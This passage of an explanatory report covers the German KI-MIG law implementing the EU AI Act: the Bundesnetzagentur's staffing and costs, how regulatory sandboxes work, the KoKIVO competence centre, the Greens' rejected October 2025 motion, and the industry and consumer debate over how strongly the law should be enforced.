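The AfD attacked the law for costing €49 million a year and creating 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. These figures are misleading side by side because the €49 million covers all public authorities in Germany. About two thirds of it, €33.1 million, falls on the states and municipalities. The AfD says the federal government refuses to compensate the states for this.

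The states' share matters because they must supervise the AI that their own police forces, schools and offices use, and a well-staffed federal agency would not make up for a shortage of state staff. The KI Bundesverband (2026), the AI industry association on whose board Kilian sits, warned that some state data protection authorities might not have enough staff to supervise effectively.

It is hard to say whether 45 posts are enough. The same people have to check AI systems, handle complaints, work for UKIM, run a sandbox and advise other authorities. But the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring start only in December 2027, so the agency has time to build up. The estimate also allows for more staff if the evaluations of the law show a need. For the 2029 evaluation, the government must ask the authorities whether they have enough money, technology and staff.

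### The warnings about recruitment

At the digital committee's hearing in May 2024, most of the experts who discussed the new authority's staffing expected it to be difficult. Roth-Isigkeit pointed out that the Act sets high requirements for the number and skills of national authorities' staff. Fetic wanted enough money from the start and secure long-term funding. She compared the authority with BaFin, which spends several hundred million euros a year, though she was not sure that AI supervision would need as much.

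Glauner doubted that public authorities would cope at all. He expected implementation to take a very long time, partly because of recruitment. He also thought private lawsuits were a bigger danger to companies than official bans, because some law firms were already stoking fears about the Act to win business. He therefore wanted the courts to build AI expertise as well.

Kilian gave the committee more practical advice, according to the Bundestag's transcript. He told it to start hiring immediately, because public recruitment is slow, and to bring in outsiders alongside experienced officials. He also wanted it to be easier for people to move between companies, universities and the supervisor, as they do in many other countries. This would help with recruitment, but an inspector who hopes to return to industry may be reluctant to upset a future employer, a risk Kilian did not address in his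 opening statement.

Pay is likely part of the problem. The state plans to spend about €110,000 in staff costs per specialist post. The salary is lower than that, and a private AI company can probably offer an experienced engineer more.

Germany did not follow Kilian's timetable. The agency prepared for its role, but the law that gave it powers came more than two years after the hearing. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, pointed out that in the meantime people had no supervisor to complain to about banned AI. The new complaints office may therefore have started with a backlog of older cases.

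A shortage of staff could also weaken the checks on real-world tests. Under the KI-MIG, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox must first send its plan to the responsible authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test is automatically approved. This protects companies from slow officials, but if the authority is overloaded, a test of hiring software on real applicants could begin before anyone has read the plan, although the Act allows the authority to stop a test later.

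### How a regulatory sandbox works

Suppose a start-up is developing software to rank job applicants and does not know whether its training data meet the Act's requirements. In a sandbox, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It applies to the authority, and the two agree on a plan that sets out what the start-up will test, how and for how long.
2. It develops and tests the software while the authority points out risks and explains what the Act requires.
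3. At the end, the authority writes a report on the results, which the start-up can use as evidence when it has to show that its product complies.

Even if it uses a sandbox, the start-up must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems before it sells the software, and it remains liable if the tests harm someone. The authority can halt the tests if it finds a serious risk that the start-up cannot reduce.

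The sandbox's main legal benefit is protection from fines. If a company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act in the sandbox. The protection extends to data protection law only if the data protection authority took part and gave guidance. Protection from fines makes the sandbox more attractive to a company that fears drawing attention to its mistakes.

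Büttner-Thiel told the 2024 hearing that sandboxes could allow fast innovation, provided companies could join them without complicated procedures. Roth-Isigkeit wanted the federal government to centralise market surveillance but could imagine leaving sandboxes and advice to the states, which could build AI innovation centres around them.

The KI-MIG partly follows both. The Bundesnetzagentur must set up and run at least one sandbox, and other competent authorities, including those of the states, may open their own. The agency must involve the responsible data protection authority, which assesses the use of personal data. Small firms and start-ups already have priority access under the Act, and the German law extends this to research institutes, universities and their spin-offs if the sandbox would help bring applied research to market.

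It is still unclear whether access will be as simple as Büttner-Thiel hoped, because EU rules set the selection criteria and the digital ministry can set further details by ordinance. The KI-MIG's section on sandboxes also gives no opening date to replace the Act's original deadline of 2 August 2026.

### KoKIVO and help for smaller firms

KoKIVO, the new competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, mainly helps other authorities. For example, a state office that normally checks machinery can ask the centre for expert help when it has to assess an AI component. Glauner had said that every sector's regulator would need its own AI knowledge. Sharing experts makes this less expensive, but each office must still know enough about AI to recognise when it should ask for help.

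In the government's bill, the centre gave this expert help only on request. The digital committee changed this so that the centre can now offer training and testing recommendations on its own initiative. The centre must also regularly involve companies, trade unions, researchers and civil society.

Companies get help directly from the agency. The Bundesgesetzblatt text requires the agency to provide general information and guidance, especially for small and medium-sized firms and start-ups, and to run training courses. But the law provides for individual advice on whether a system counts as high-risk only when a public body asks for it, and the responsible ministry must pay. Whether a system is high-risk is often the most important question for a small company. The law does not forbid the agency to answer it for companies, but it gives them no right to an answer.

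Some of this help existed before the law. In July 2025 the agency opened its AI Service Desk, a contact point aimed mainly at smaller firms. On its *AI Act* page, the Bundesnetzagentur also directs firms to an "AI compliance compass", a first check of whether the Act matters to them. It warns there that its information is not binding, since only the courts can settle what the Act means. The page mentions no sandbox that firms can join, but most of its text still describes the agency's role as a future one, so it is weak evidence of what else was running by late 2026.

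A firm that asks the agency for advice may reveal that it is breaking the rules and so risk a fine. Büttner-Thiel's proposal to separate advisers from inspectors would reduce firms' fear of this, but the KI-MIG's provisions on advice and sandboxes do not require this separation. The agency could choose to separate them anyway, but with only 35 specialist posts it may need the same experts for both jobs.

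### The Greens' motion of October 2025

The Greens made the most detailed parliamentary proposal on these questions in a motion that Lenhard and colleagues submitted on 21 October 2025, seven months after Außendorf left parliament. They supported the Bundesnetzagentur as supervisor but complained that the ministry's draft law lacked a clear budget for posts and equipment. The motion contained 17 demands, and the law met few of the main ones in full.

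| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bring the bill to the Bundestag in 2025 | Not met; it arrived in March 2026 |
| Give the Bundesnetzagentur enough posts and fill them promptly | Partly met; there is an estimate, but later budgets decide |
| Put UKIM in a separate department with its own head | Not met; the agency's leaders run it |
| Give KoKIVO its own research budget | Not met; the agency may carry out studies, but the law sets aside no research budget |
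| Name the open-source community in the rules on innovation support | Not met |
| Create an independent advisory council with its own office and budget | Not met; KoKIVO must consult outside groups instead |
| Set binding deadlines for handling complaints | Not met; the law requires only an accessible complaints system |
| Keep the AI Act's original timetable | Not met; the EU postponed the high-risk duties |

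The Bundestag could not meet the last demand itself, so the Greens were asking the government to argue for it in Brussels. The demand also fitted awkwardly with the rest of the motion. Germany had no supervisor at the time, so keeping the original dates would have meant applying the high-risk rules only days after the agency received its powers. The Greens wanted to solve this by speeding up the German law, but by June 2026 it was too late.

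The KI-MIG gives research institutes priority access to sandboxes, which matches one of the requests in the Greens' motion, that sandboxes be explicitly open to innovations from research. The Greens also suggested a sandbox for the security authorities, to find out whether constitutional and EU law would allow the police to identify suspects in the most serious cases by comparing images with those on the internet.

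The digital committee rejected the motion on 10 June 2026. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and AfD voted against it, only the Greens voted for it, and Die Linke abstained. According to the Bundestag, the Social Democrats argued that the government's bill already met the motion's central aims and that events in Brussels had made the motion outdated. The first claim is too generous, because the bill left out many of the motion's demands. Die Linke considered the motion unnecessary because the Greens had since put most of it into a newer 21-point resolution. Die Linke voted for that resolution, but the committee rejected it too.

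In the same meeting, the Greens voted against the government's bill. They said the supervisors remained too weak and lacked resources, clear responsibilities and truly independent oversight. They abstained on the governing parties' amendments, which added the two extra posts and the evaluations. The next day, the full Bundestag passed the law and rejected the Greens' motion. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Amtliches Protokoll 83. Sitzung des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026) does not record how each party voted, so the Greens' "no" is on record only for the committee, where they also announced that they would reject the law.

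In a later motion, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, they referred to their October 2025 demands and again called for strong, independent supervisors.

### Light procedures or strong enforcement

Industry's main argument is that complicated supervision hurts small firms most. The DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of industry and commerce, wanted fast, competent and business-friendly supervision, and rules that companies could follow without expensive outside advice. It feared the ministry's draft would not deliver this. In its statement for the March 2026 hearing, the KI Bundesverband (2026) made a similar point about its members, many of which have neither a large compliance budget nor a legal department. The association had also complained that companies working across Germany would get no real one-stop shop and would face different enforcement from state to state.

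These are good arguments for clear guidance and a single contact, but weaker ones for fewer checks. The duties come from the EU, so a German authority can make them easier to understand but cannot waive them. Weak enforcement also puts companies that obey the rules at a disadvantage against those that save money by ignoring them.

Unlike some in industry, Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom welcomed the law in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), because companies would finally know which authority was responsible for what.

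Consumer groups focus on the people affected by AI systems' decisions. Ehrig told the 2024 hearing that the Act gives consumers a right to an explanation of certain AI decisions and a right to complain, but that it would build trust only if the supervisors took consumers' interests into account. She wanted authorities to involve consumer representatives when investigating systems that may violate consumer rights, and supported an independent advisory council. AlgorithmWatch argued that the Act's value for fundamental rights would depend largely on how effectively the authorities enforced it.

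Glauner disagreed at the same hearing, saying the Act was unnecessary because other laws already applied to AI. He worried that Germany would fall behind while companies everywhere were making investment decisions for years ahead. Büttner-Thiel added that German companies invested only about half as much in AI as American ones. But neither point addresses Ehrig's concern about a person wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring system. Other laws may help that person, but the Act's right to an explanation makes it easier to find out what went wrong.

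Both sides want a competent authority and one clear point of contact, and the Christian Democrats told the committee that supervision and innovation did not conflict. The main conflict is over how the agency uses its few experts, since an expert who spends a month on a sandbox project cannot investigate complaints during that time.

The Bundestag has slightly encouraged the agency to focus on advice. The resolution it passed with the law asks for regular reviews of whether the agency's advice is efficient, effective and practical, and the agency must develop indicators to measure this. The resolution asks for no such indicators for investigations, and the law sets no deadline for dealing with complaints.
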